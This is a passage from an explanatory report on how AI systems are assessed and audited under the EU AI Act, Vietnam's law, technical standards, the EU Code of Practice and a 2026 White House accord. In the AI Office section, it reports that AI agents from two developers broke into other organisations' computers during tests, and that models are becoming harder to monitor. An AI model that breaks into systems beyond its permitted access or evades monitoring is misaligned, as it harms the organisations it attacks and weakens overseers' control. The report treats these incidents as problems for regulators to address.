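5. It issues a certificate or refuses one. If the training data fail the requirements, Larch must retrain the system before applying again.
6. After certification it audits Larch periodically, with access to the premises where Larch designs and tests the system, and may test the system again.

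In principle, these powers are stronger than an auditor's under the Illinois law, because the notified body judges the product against public requirements and can keep it off the market. But the restriction on model access may slow its work. The body will seldom need the parameters if documents and data are enough to explain a face-recognition system's errors, but otherwise it must first spend time proving that they are insufficient.

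If Larch follows the notified-body route for a system meant for a police force, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, it can't choose its examiner. A market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale, acts as the notified body.

### How a country designates a notified body

An organisation that wants to assess AI systems applies to the notifying authority in its own country. Under Article 29, as reproduced by Springlex, it can submit a certificate from the national accreditation body or, if it has none, other evidence that it meets the requirements. DATUREX's *Recital 126* summarises those requirements as independence, competence, freedom from conflicts of interest and suitable cybersecurity. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. *Notification*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur,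 explains that the term "notified body" refers to this official communication.

A body's designation covers only certain kinds of AI. The Digital Omnibus added a list of codes that specify the product or biometric use and the underlying technology. Larch would need a body with the code for remote biometric identification and, most likely, the one for image and video processing. A body that knows medical devices but has never tested a language model should not get a code for generative AI. Another code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents, for which competence will be harder to define.

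The Commission takes charge of the assessment for some systems. If Larch had built its product on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models, would supervise the product too. Any notified body would then act on the Commission's behalf, but Larch would still pay it directly.

Member states had designated at most a handful of notified bodies for the Act by early 2026. Article 35 of the *EU AI Act* requires the Commission to keep an up-to-date public list of these bodies and the activities each may perform, so the current number can be checked there. Bodies already designated under product laws can assess AI in the products those laws cover for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if their authorities have checked certain requirements. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The high-risk rules for products start only in August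 2028, after this interim period ends, so the period will help manufacturers that want an early assessment more than those that wait.

### Changes and checks after the sale

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the developer doesn't intend to sell the changed system to anyone new. Under the Act, a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects compliance or the system's purpose. If Cedar adapts its software to choose which employees to dismiss, it must reassess the software. Cedar doesn't need a new assessment if the software learns from new applications every month and the original documentation described those changes and their limits. Whether a change requires reassessment therefore depends largely on how broadly Cedar words that description, and under internal control Cedar's own staff approve the wording.

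Market surveillance authorities are supposed to catch what the developer missed. They can demand documentation and data, and even source code if other ways of checking conformity have failed. They receive reports of serious incidents and can order a developer to correct, withdraw or recall a system. Under the amended Act, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get documents through the market surveillance authorities. In Cedar's case, an equality body that hears from rejected women could obtain the test results showing the three-point gap.

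All this requires staff, because if an authority never examines a file, internal control is the only check. In July 2026, Germany's upper house of parliament cleared an implementing law that concentrates AI market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed the law in *KI-MIG* and called for the authorities to build up capacity quickly. Its members sell certification, so it has an interest in strict enforcement, but it is right that the authorities need capacity.

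### The new timetable

The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products is now 2 August 2028. The rules for designating notified bodies already apply. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records its vote on the amendments as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

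The official reasons are that standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and that member states were slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements. The European standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline and its extension to August 2025. Without standards, a company such as Cedar would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and a small company might have spent a lot of money on the wrong guess.

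The EU's data-protection authorities, whom the legislators had to consult, expressed concern in January 2026 about postponing core protections while AI was changing so quickly. Another objection is that the official reasons for delay don't apply equally to every system. A shortage of notified bodies is a good reason to delay the rules for Larch but not for Cedar, which doesn't need a notified body. For Cedar, the case for delay depends on the missing standards and authorities.

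The delay also exempts more systems, because those on the market before the new date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Under a recital, one unit sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model. If Cedar launches in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it can keep selling the software for years without any conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Software for private employers has no such deadline, which seems a worse defect than the sixteen-month delay.

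### General-purpose models

Conformity assessment suits products with a specific use. The Act has no conformity assessment, by either the developer or a notified body, for general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do tasks as different as writing a poem and searching for flaws in a bank's software. Developers of the most capable models must instead evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois. Developers can use a Code of Practice to show compliance.

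The AI Office can check on developers afterwards by requesting documents and information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, using its own staff or independent experts. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a developer that doesn't answer a request can get a second one, and then a fine. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3 per cent of annual turnover.

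The Digital Omnibus gave the Office further powers over AI *systems* that run on the same company's model, such as ChatGPT. Officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office may also appoint outside auditors. The power of entry applies only within the EU, so it would not cover an American developer's main laboratory.

An evaluation by the AI Office could be a regulatory audit, or something closer to an inspection if a particular accident prompted it. Either way, the Office chooses whom to examine and when, and a model can go on sale without anyone outside the developer having examined it. A notified body, by contrast, examines a system like Larch's before it is released to the public.

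### How the AI Office has used its powers

The Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In the last week of August it sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the recipients but said they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Office asked the recipients how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

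By then, two developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had entered three organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes his warning that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

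dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents that they volunteered insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes the questions: how many incidents had there been, where did they affect the EU, and what had the companies changed in their risk assessment and security? The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

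*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet used its power to evaluate a model in these cases.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could still treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment. Much may depend on whether each model was already on sale in the EU, and the Commission has declined to say which versions are available there. If the exemption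 applies, the Office would have little power over a dangerous model during the months when only its developer is using it. The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments would cover that period.

In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. An information request alone can't provide that verification, because the developer writes the answer.

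### Vietnam's version

Vietnam's AI law draws heavily on the EU's, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including conformity assessment requirement* describes a similar basic duty to carry out a conformity assessment of a high-risk system before use and again after any significant change.

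Vietnam and the EU differ mainly in which AI systems need an outside examination. In Vietnam, the prime minister can require a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, to have a certificate from a recognised assessment body by putting it on a list. Developers of unlisted high-risk systems may assess the systems themselves or hire such a body. In the EU, a developer of biometric systems can avoid an outside examination by following standards.

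Vietnam is also moving faster than the EU. A government decision listing 46 AI systems took effect on 15 August 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the deadline for existing high-risk systems is 1 March 2027, or September 2027 in education, health care and banking. By contrast, Cedar's software might not need an assessment at all if it is sold in the EU before December 2027 and never redesigned.

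## The standards that auditors apply

The notified body that examines Larch's face-recognition system and the auditor who will visit a developer in Illinois both need rules to work from. Some standards set requirements for the developer or its system, some set out how to carry out an audit, and some define who is competent to do one. Food hygiene rules similarly cover how hot cooked chicken must get, how an inspector measures the temperature, and what training the inspector needs. The temperature requirement is of little use if inspectors measure incorrectly.

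| Standard | What it governs | What it demands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The developer or deployer | A management system for AI, with a policy, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and corrective action | How much risk is acceptable, and which parts of the company the system covers |
| EN 18286:2026 | The developer | A quality management system for complying with the EU AI Act, from design to monitoring after sale | Numerical limits, and most technical requirements for the AI itself |
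| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Anyone who builds or uses AI | Nothing binding; it recommends practices under the headings govern, map, measure and manage | How much risk to tolerate, and when a company has done enough |
| ISAE 3000 (Revised) | The audit, and partly the auditor | Suitable criteria, independence, sufficient evidence and a written conclusion | The criteria themselves, and every test specific to AI |
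| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | The certification body | Auditors who understand AI, enough time for each audit, and impartiality | How to test a model |

A company can hire a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001 and then advertise the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements for these certification bodies to the general ones for certifying management systems. Meeting those requirements doesn't qualify a certification body to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

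An auditor can use the framework from NIST, the US standards institute, if a developer has committed to particular practices in it, although the framework isn't designed for certification. An Illinois developer that writes "we follow the NIST framework" into its safety plan gives its auditor only a vague criterion. If the plan names the practices the developer will follow and how often, the auditor can check whether it did so.

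Accountants use ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, for work other than auditing past financial statements, such as checking sustainability reports. It requires the auditor to determine at the outset whether the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor who applied this requirement strictly might refuse to give an opinion on a safety plan that promises only to "consider" the risks.

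### How a European standard acquires legal force

Only a *harmonised standard* gives a developer a legal advantage under the AI Act. EN 18286, the first for the Act, went through these steps:

1. *Request.* The Commission asks the European standards organisations for standards on particular legal requirements. It sent its first AI request to two of them, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, and replaced it in 2025 to match the final Act.
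2. *Drafting.* A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, writes the text. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, appoint its experts. Commission officials attend and comment, but can't vote and don't draft.
3. *National votes.* The national bodies collect public comments on the draft and vote on it in an "enquiry". The draft of EN 18286 reached this stage in October 2025. A second, formal vote normally follows, but that same month CEN and CENELEC allowed AI standards to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.
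4. *Assessment and citation.* The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
5. *Objection.* A member state or the European Parliament can object to a cited standard. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation came almost three years and five months after the first request.

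Citation creates the *presumption of conformity*. If Larch follows EN 18286, an authority that thinks its quality management is unlawful has to show why. Larch may design its own system instead, but then it must show how that system meets the Act. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an annex lists which clauses correspond to which requirements. Following EN 18286 therefore creates no presumption that Larch's software recognises faces accurately.

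Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The European Commission ruled out using the standard for the Act's quality management requirement, citing "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company manages risks to its own objectives as well as to other people, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The standard still overlaps a good deal with EN 18286, the European standard being drafted for that requirement. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286*, took its clause on documenting failures unchanged from ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company would already have done some of the work the draft requires.

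### The standards still missing

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas and has cited one, for quality management. The other nine areas are risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Most of these concern the AI itself, so an auditor would need those standards to decide whether a product is good enough.

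The risk management standard is fairly far along. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European trade union confederation, reports that JTC 21 finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of the public enquiry. The German standards body lists an English draft from June 2026 and a bilingual one from October. According to a Luxembourg government factsheet on Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and is developing 35 more. But the published ones include technical reports, and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, that don't specify how accurate Larch's software has to be.

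Some of the delay may come from how precise the standards must be. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Under the checklist they used, requirements must leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and tests must be reproducible by others. These demands are reasonable for the strength of a lift cable but much harder to meet for human oversight, where an auditor has to judge whether a tired employee would overrule the software.

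The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems start to apply on 2 December 2027. The Commission told the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it wasn't planning to write common specifications in place of the standards. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps, and would reconsider writing common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance would help Cedar decide what to do, but it wouldn't create a presumption of conformity.

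### The complaint about secrecy

The Commission was writing to the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, because the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to her in July 2025. The group argued that the public has a right to know who writes rules with legal effect, and that large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

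The Commission replied that it didn't have this information. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission did cite a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because an "independent" could be a consultant with industry clients.

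The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. In the *James Elliott Construction* case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission argues that this applies only once a standard has been cited, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. It also argues that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. By the Commission's reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October 2026. The commercial argument seems much stronger for draft text, which the two organisations hope to sell in finished form, than for a list of the drafters' employers.

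Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still suggested more openness, and her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission doesn't have to follow the suggestions, and it can only encourage CEN and CENELEC to be more open, since they are private organisations with their own rules.

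When a clause is ambiguous, an auditor who wasn't at the drafting meetings has to guess what it means, because the minutes are secret. The minutes might show what the drafters meant, or that they chose vague words because they couldn't agree.

### Monitoring after sale, from law to audit finding

Suppose Larch has its certificate and has sold its system to twelve stadiums. The software alerts a steward whenever it matches a spectator to a banned person. During a periodic audit, a notified body checks how Larch monitors the system in use. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has a clause on this monitoring, though the published version may word it differently.

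| Step | In Larch's case |
|---|---|
| Legal text | The AI Act requires Larch to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still complies |
| Standard clause | Larch must plan its monitoring, gather information from users and logs, define what counts as a breach, and act on breaches |
| Larch's own rule | At most 10 wrongful alerts per 100,000 spectators, averaged over all stadiums each quarter |
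| Audit test | The auditor picks 12 matches at three stadiums and recounts the wrongful alerts from original records |
| Acceptable evidence | Time-stamped system logs, the stewards' own incident books, and records of who reviewed the figures and what they did |
| Failing result | Larch's figures leave out wrongful alerts that the stewards recorded |

About 480,000 people attended the 12 matches. Larch's dashboard shows 24 wrongful alerts, or 5 per 100,000 people, which is well within its limit. The stewards' books show 60, or 12.5 per 100,000. The counts differ because Larch includes only the alerts that stewards report on an online form, and many stewards have stopped filling it in.

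Larch's limit applies to all twelve stadiums over a whole quarter, so the auditor can't conclude that Larch has exceeded it. She can still report a *nonconformity*, a failure to meet a requirement, because Larch doesn't know whether it has exceeded the limit. The draft requires Larch to gather the information it needs for monitoring, including from the organisations that use its system. A signed monitoring policy and a screenshot of the dashboard wouldn't change the finding.

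Under the draft, Larch would have to deal with the consequences, find out how far the problem extends, remove its cause and later check that the remedy worked, so reminding the stewards about the form would not be enough. Larch would probably need to recount alerts at the other nine stadiums and collect the data in a way that doesn't depend on busy stewards. If the recount linked the software to a serious incident, such as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, Larch would have to report it to the authorities within 15 days.

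The stewards don't record anyone's ethnicity, so Larch can't tell whether its system wrongly stops Black spectators more often than white ones. The draft describes monitoring as particularly important for people at risk of discrimination, but only in a note, and notes in standards explain requirements without adding to them. So one auditor might record a second nonconformity because Larch has ignored an obvious danger, while another might only recommend an improvement.

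### Does a management standard certify only paperwork?

Larch chose its own limit. If it had chosen 20 wrongful alerts per 100,000, even the stewards' figure would have been within the limit, and a company with accurate records and a lax limit would have passed. Critics object that management-system standards certify paperwork and leave safety to the company. For example, Alder, the hypothetical developer with the fifty-question biology quiz, could probably get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by running its quiz on schedule and filing the results.

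The objection also applies to standards still in draft. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the draft European risk management standard requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Under the Commission's own checklist, a harmonised standard's requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence or resources, yet the only standard the Commission has cited for the Act is about how a company organises itself. There is a good reason for this exception, since the Act itself requires a quality management system, but the absence of any cited product standard shows how far those standards have fallen behind.

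Defenders of management standards can reply that an auditor needs records to find anything. The notified body discovered Larch's undercount because Larch had written down a limit and the stewards had kept books. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe poor documentation and logging as a major obstacle to AI audits. They attribute the problem partly to developers who work on several projects at once and tend to see record-keeping as slow and optional. A management standard makes record-keeping part of the job. It also covers what a company does after an update, when earlier test results may no longer apply.

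EN 18286 goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 in this respect. Its draft defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the draft, a management system is effective only if the AI systems it covers also meet the standard's requirements. An auditor could therefore challenge a limit that was plainly too lax, even if Larch had followed every procedure.

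The reply justifies having management standards, but it doesn't justify treating a certificate as evidence that a product is safe. Someone still has to decide how many innocent spectators a stadium may stop. If neither the law nor a standard sets that number, the company does, and the auditor can intervene only when the number is hard to defend.

### "Generally accepted" by whom?

American lawmakers have told auditors of frontier AI to follow "generally accepted" practice. In financial audits, that phrase refers to published rules from a recognised body. Verma and colleagues point out that AI auditing has nothing comparable to the established tools, metrics and processes of finance or health care, so it isn't obvious what the phrase means for AI audits.

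Davis and colleagues found 58 documents on system integration by searching six databases in November 2024, adding papers from their own collections and screening 4,259 documents in all. Most of the 58 propose a method rather than apply one, and the proposals include more than 28 approaches, from scorecards to simulations. Health care was the most common application, at 34.5 per cent. Only 29.3 per cent dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI, the kinds closest to what an Illinois auditor will examine.

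Davis and colleagues compare this with aviation, where independent external auditors follow a standard or certification scheme step by step. They found large gaps between AI audits and these expectations, and roles that differed from those in a traditional independent audit. Their review left out ISO and IEEE standards, it covers research papers more than the unpublished work of commercial auditors, and its search ended before ISO/IEC 42006 and EN 18286 came out. It is therefore good evidence that researchers hadn't settled on a method by late 2024, but weaker evidence about what audit firms do now.

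A court or regulator could read "generally accepted" narrowly, as covering only the practices that auditors in many fields agree on: planning their work, staying independent, choosing their own samples, keeping records and stating what they couldn't check. ISAE 3000 and ISO's auditing guidelines contain most of these. Under this reading, an auditor who let the developer pick the sample or kept no notes would fall short, even in a new field. But an auditor wouldn't fall short by choosing one test for biological weapons over another, because experts haven't agreed on the right test.

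This reading is adequate for most of what Illinois requires. To learn whether Birch cut its biologists' testing from two weeks to three days, an auditor needs dated records and interviews, which are ordinary audit methods. The reading would be much less useful for the adequacy assessments in the FRONTIER Act, where the assessor must judge whether two weeks was enough.

### A board to write the audit standards

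Manheim and colleagues want a permanent AI audit standards board to take responsibility for audit standards, develop auditing methods and revise them as the technology changes. They argue that publishing more audit standards without such a board is harmful, because inconsistent standards multiply and people ignore them. They model the board on institutions that maintain the rules in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and accounting.

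A board would give "generally accepted" a definite meaning, since a legislature could refer to whatever the board had most recently published. It might also be faster. When JTC 21 received its first request in May 2023, few people worried about AI agents breaking into other companies' computers, but this had happened several times by the time the Commission cited EN 18286. A board that could issue a new audit procedure within weeks of such an incident would be very useful.

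The board's speed would depend on how it was set up, though. JTC 21 is slow partly because it consults many countries and tries to reach consensus. A board that skipped those steps would face the same complaints about secrecy and industry influence, and the complaints would be more justified. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to write audit procedures work for the developers or hope to sell audits to them. Each country might also set up its own board, which would recreate the inconsistency that Manheim and colleagues want to end.

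Another objection is that a single official method could do harm while the science is still developing. If every auditor uses the same test for dangerous capabilities, developers can prepare their models for it, and a flaw in the test affects every audit at once. This gives some support to Fathom's argument for letting licensed verifiers compete over methods. The objection is much weaker for procedural rules, because nobody benefits from auditors competing over whether to keep records. A board could begin with rules on sampling, evidence and reporting, and publish a list of tests that have failed, such as multiple-choice quizzes used as proof that a model can't assist in a laboratory.

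The FRONTIER Act would create something close to such a board. The Under Secretary would have to approve each verification organisation's methods before licensing it, so the office would gradually build a record of the methods it had accepted. If it published its reasons, other auditors could learn from them and critics could dispute them.

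## Guidance written jointly by authorities and AI developers

Many of the criteria needed to audit frontier AI don't exist yet, and a large share of the people who could draft them work for the developers, so authorities have begun to write some guidance with the companies. This is *co-regulation* if the law sets the goal, companies help to write the detailed rules, and officials supervise the result. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most developed example. An accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is much looser and probably isn't co-regulation.

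In co-regulation, developers help to draft a rule, but following it counts towards legal compliance only because officials have approved it. For example, developers might help an authority draft a rule that biologists must test a new model for two weeks before release. If developers settled on the two weeks among themselves, without officials, that would be self-regulation. If officials drafted the rule and read the developers' comments before deciding, that would be consultation. Officials can also hand the drafting to a standards body, as the Commission did for high-risk systems.

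### What an auditor needs to know first

Birch, the hypothetical developer with the strong safety plan, cut its biologists' testing from two weeks to three days before it released a small update. An auditor can establish this from dated records, but she can't judge it until someone has settled whether the testing rule covers small updates and what result would have obliged Birch to hold the model back. She also needs to know whether she can rely on a summary that Birch's staff wrote afterwards or needs the original logs. If she wants to repeat a test on a version without safeguards, she needs a place to do it where the model can't be stolen. An Illinois auditor must also describe and explain any "material" deviation, so she needs to know whether a cut of eleven days counts as one.

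Guidance has to settle scope, thresholds, evidence, secure access and materiality, because an authority can't compare audits if each developer settles these for itself. Materiality is particularly difficult. Accountants treat an error as material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. An AI auditor might similarly ask whether the missing tests could have changed the decision to release. The biologists never did the other eleven days of work on Birch, so that question can't be answered there.

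### Who wrote the Code of Practice

Nine people led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter, which sets out one way to meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. The three chairs were Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, and say the Commission appointed them nine months earlier.

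Developers had several chances to influence the text. They belonged to a plenary that also included academics and campaign groups, and its members could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the chairs revised the commitments after reviewing feedback on the second draft. At the third-draft stage, the European Commission opened the working groups to everyone in the plenary but also offered dedicated workshops to developers and to member states. The chairs planned further workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models.

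Developers therefore had closer contact with the drafters than most participants did, but the chairs wrote the text. An engineer on a standards committee can have more direct control, because committee members draft the text themselves. Developers also stayed involved after the Code was published on 10 July 2025. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help everyone apply the Code consistently, so they have a say in how officials interpret it.

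### Outside evaluators, from first draft to last

The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder, a technology news site, and gave the AI Office and suitable third parties as examples of testers. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, mentions later discussions about removing outside evaluation. The final version kept the requirement but made it more precise and added two exceptions.

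The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires independent outsiders, as well as the developer's own staff, to test a model for each systemic risk before it goes on the market. The outsiders need expertise in that risk, experience of testing models and good information security. The developer must give them enough access, information and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Appendix 3.5, which contains the requirement, no longer gives the AI Office as an example of a tester.

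A developer may skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, a cheaper version of a developer's flagship qualifies if it scores no higher than the flagship on quick benchmark tests, creates no materially different way for a disaster to happen, and has no known feature that would materially raise the risk. The developer must justify this in its report to the AI Office. The exception is reasonable for a weaker copy and would rarely cover a new flagship, since developers usually release new flagships because they score higher. Oddly, a model already on sale before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, if the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

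The other exception is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It may go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter more in practice, because good evaluators are scarce and the developer sets the terms it offers them. If Birch offered a low fee and a poor contract and every qualified evaluator declined, it could argue that it had met the condition. The AI Office would have to look at the offer to know whether the search was serious.

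Even when no exception applies, these evaluations aren't quite audits, because the developer judges the results against risk limits that it chose and justified. The developer also regularly reviews the framework's adequacy and its own compliance with it, at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The Code partly makes up for this by giving the AI Office the unredacted framework, whereas Illinois officials won't routinely receive an unredacted audit report.

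### Signing and refusing

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

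Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Other developers have to show compliance by their own means, as xAI must on transparency and copyright. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

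Signing the Code offers developers limited protection. Under its terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a developer has obeyed the law, and the Commission questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins although both had signed. The Code may make a bigger difference to officials. If a signatory gave its evaluators four days, the AI Office can cite the Code's figure of 20 and ask for an explanation. With Meta, which did not sign, it would first have to argue about what the Act's general duty to evaluate a model requires.

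### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text, each company should set up four layers of control:

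1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

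The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and will have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the fourth layer is weaker, as each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

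The order of these deadlines is strange, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to be audited against. An auditor hired early could help write the standards, but she would later be checking her own work. Avani Desai, who runs the assurance firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

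The accord also sets no external criterion, no deadline for the auditor, and no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. An audit under the accord would not currently be a regulatory audit, because the auditor reports to the company's board and no authority has committed to relying on the result.

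| Matter to settle | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier models in training and in use |
| Thresholds | The developer defines measurable risk levels and justifies them to the AI Office | Each company's own minimum standards, due in January 2027 |
| Evidence | Test results and methods, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Left open |
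| Access | Adequate access for evaluators, including to versions with the fewest safeguards | Left open |
| Materiality | No cut-off; the developer's review covers every departure from its framework | Left open |

Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation. That term seems right because, although the government signed, no law sets the goal and no official has to approve the companies' standards. The accord could still develop into co-regulation. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

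The accord's main advantage is speed. If they keep to their dates, six of the most important AI companies will have external auditors a year before the Illinois audit duty begins, without waiting for a divided Congress to act. However, experience with similar promises elsewhere is discouraging. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own safety and environmental programme, improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Six AI companies under close public attention may behave better than a large trade association, but the accord has the same weakness, since a company that breaks it loses little except reputation.

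### Do developers have to help write the rules?

The argument that they do runs roughly like this.

1. Auditors need guidance specific enough to check a company against.
2. Writing it takes detailed knowledge of how developers train, test and protect their newest models.
3. Developers hold much of this knowledge and keep part of it secret.
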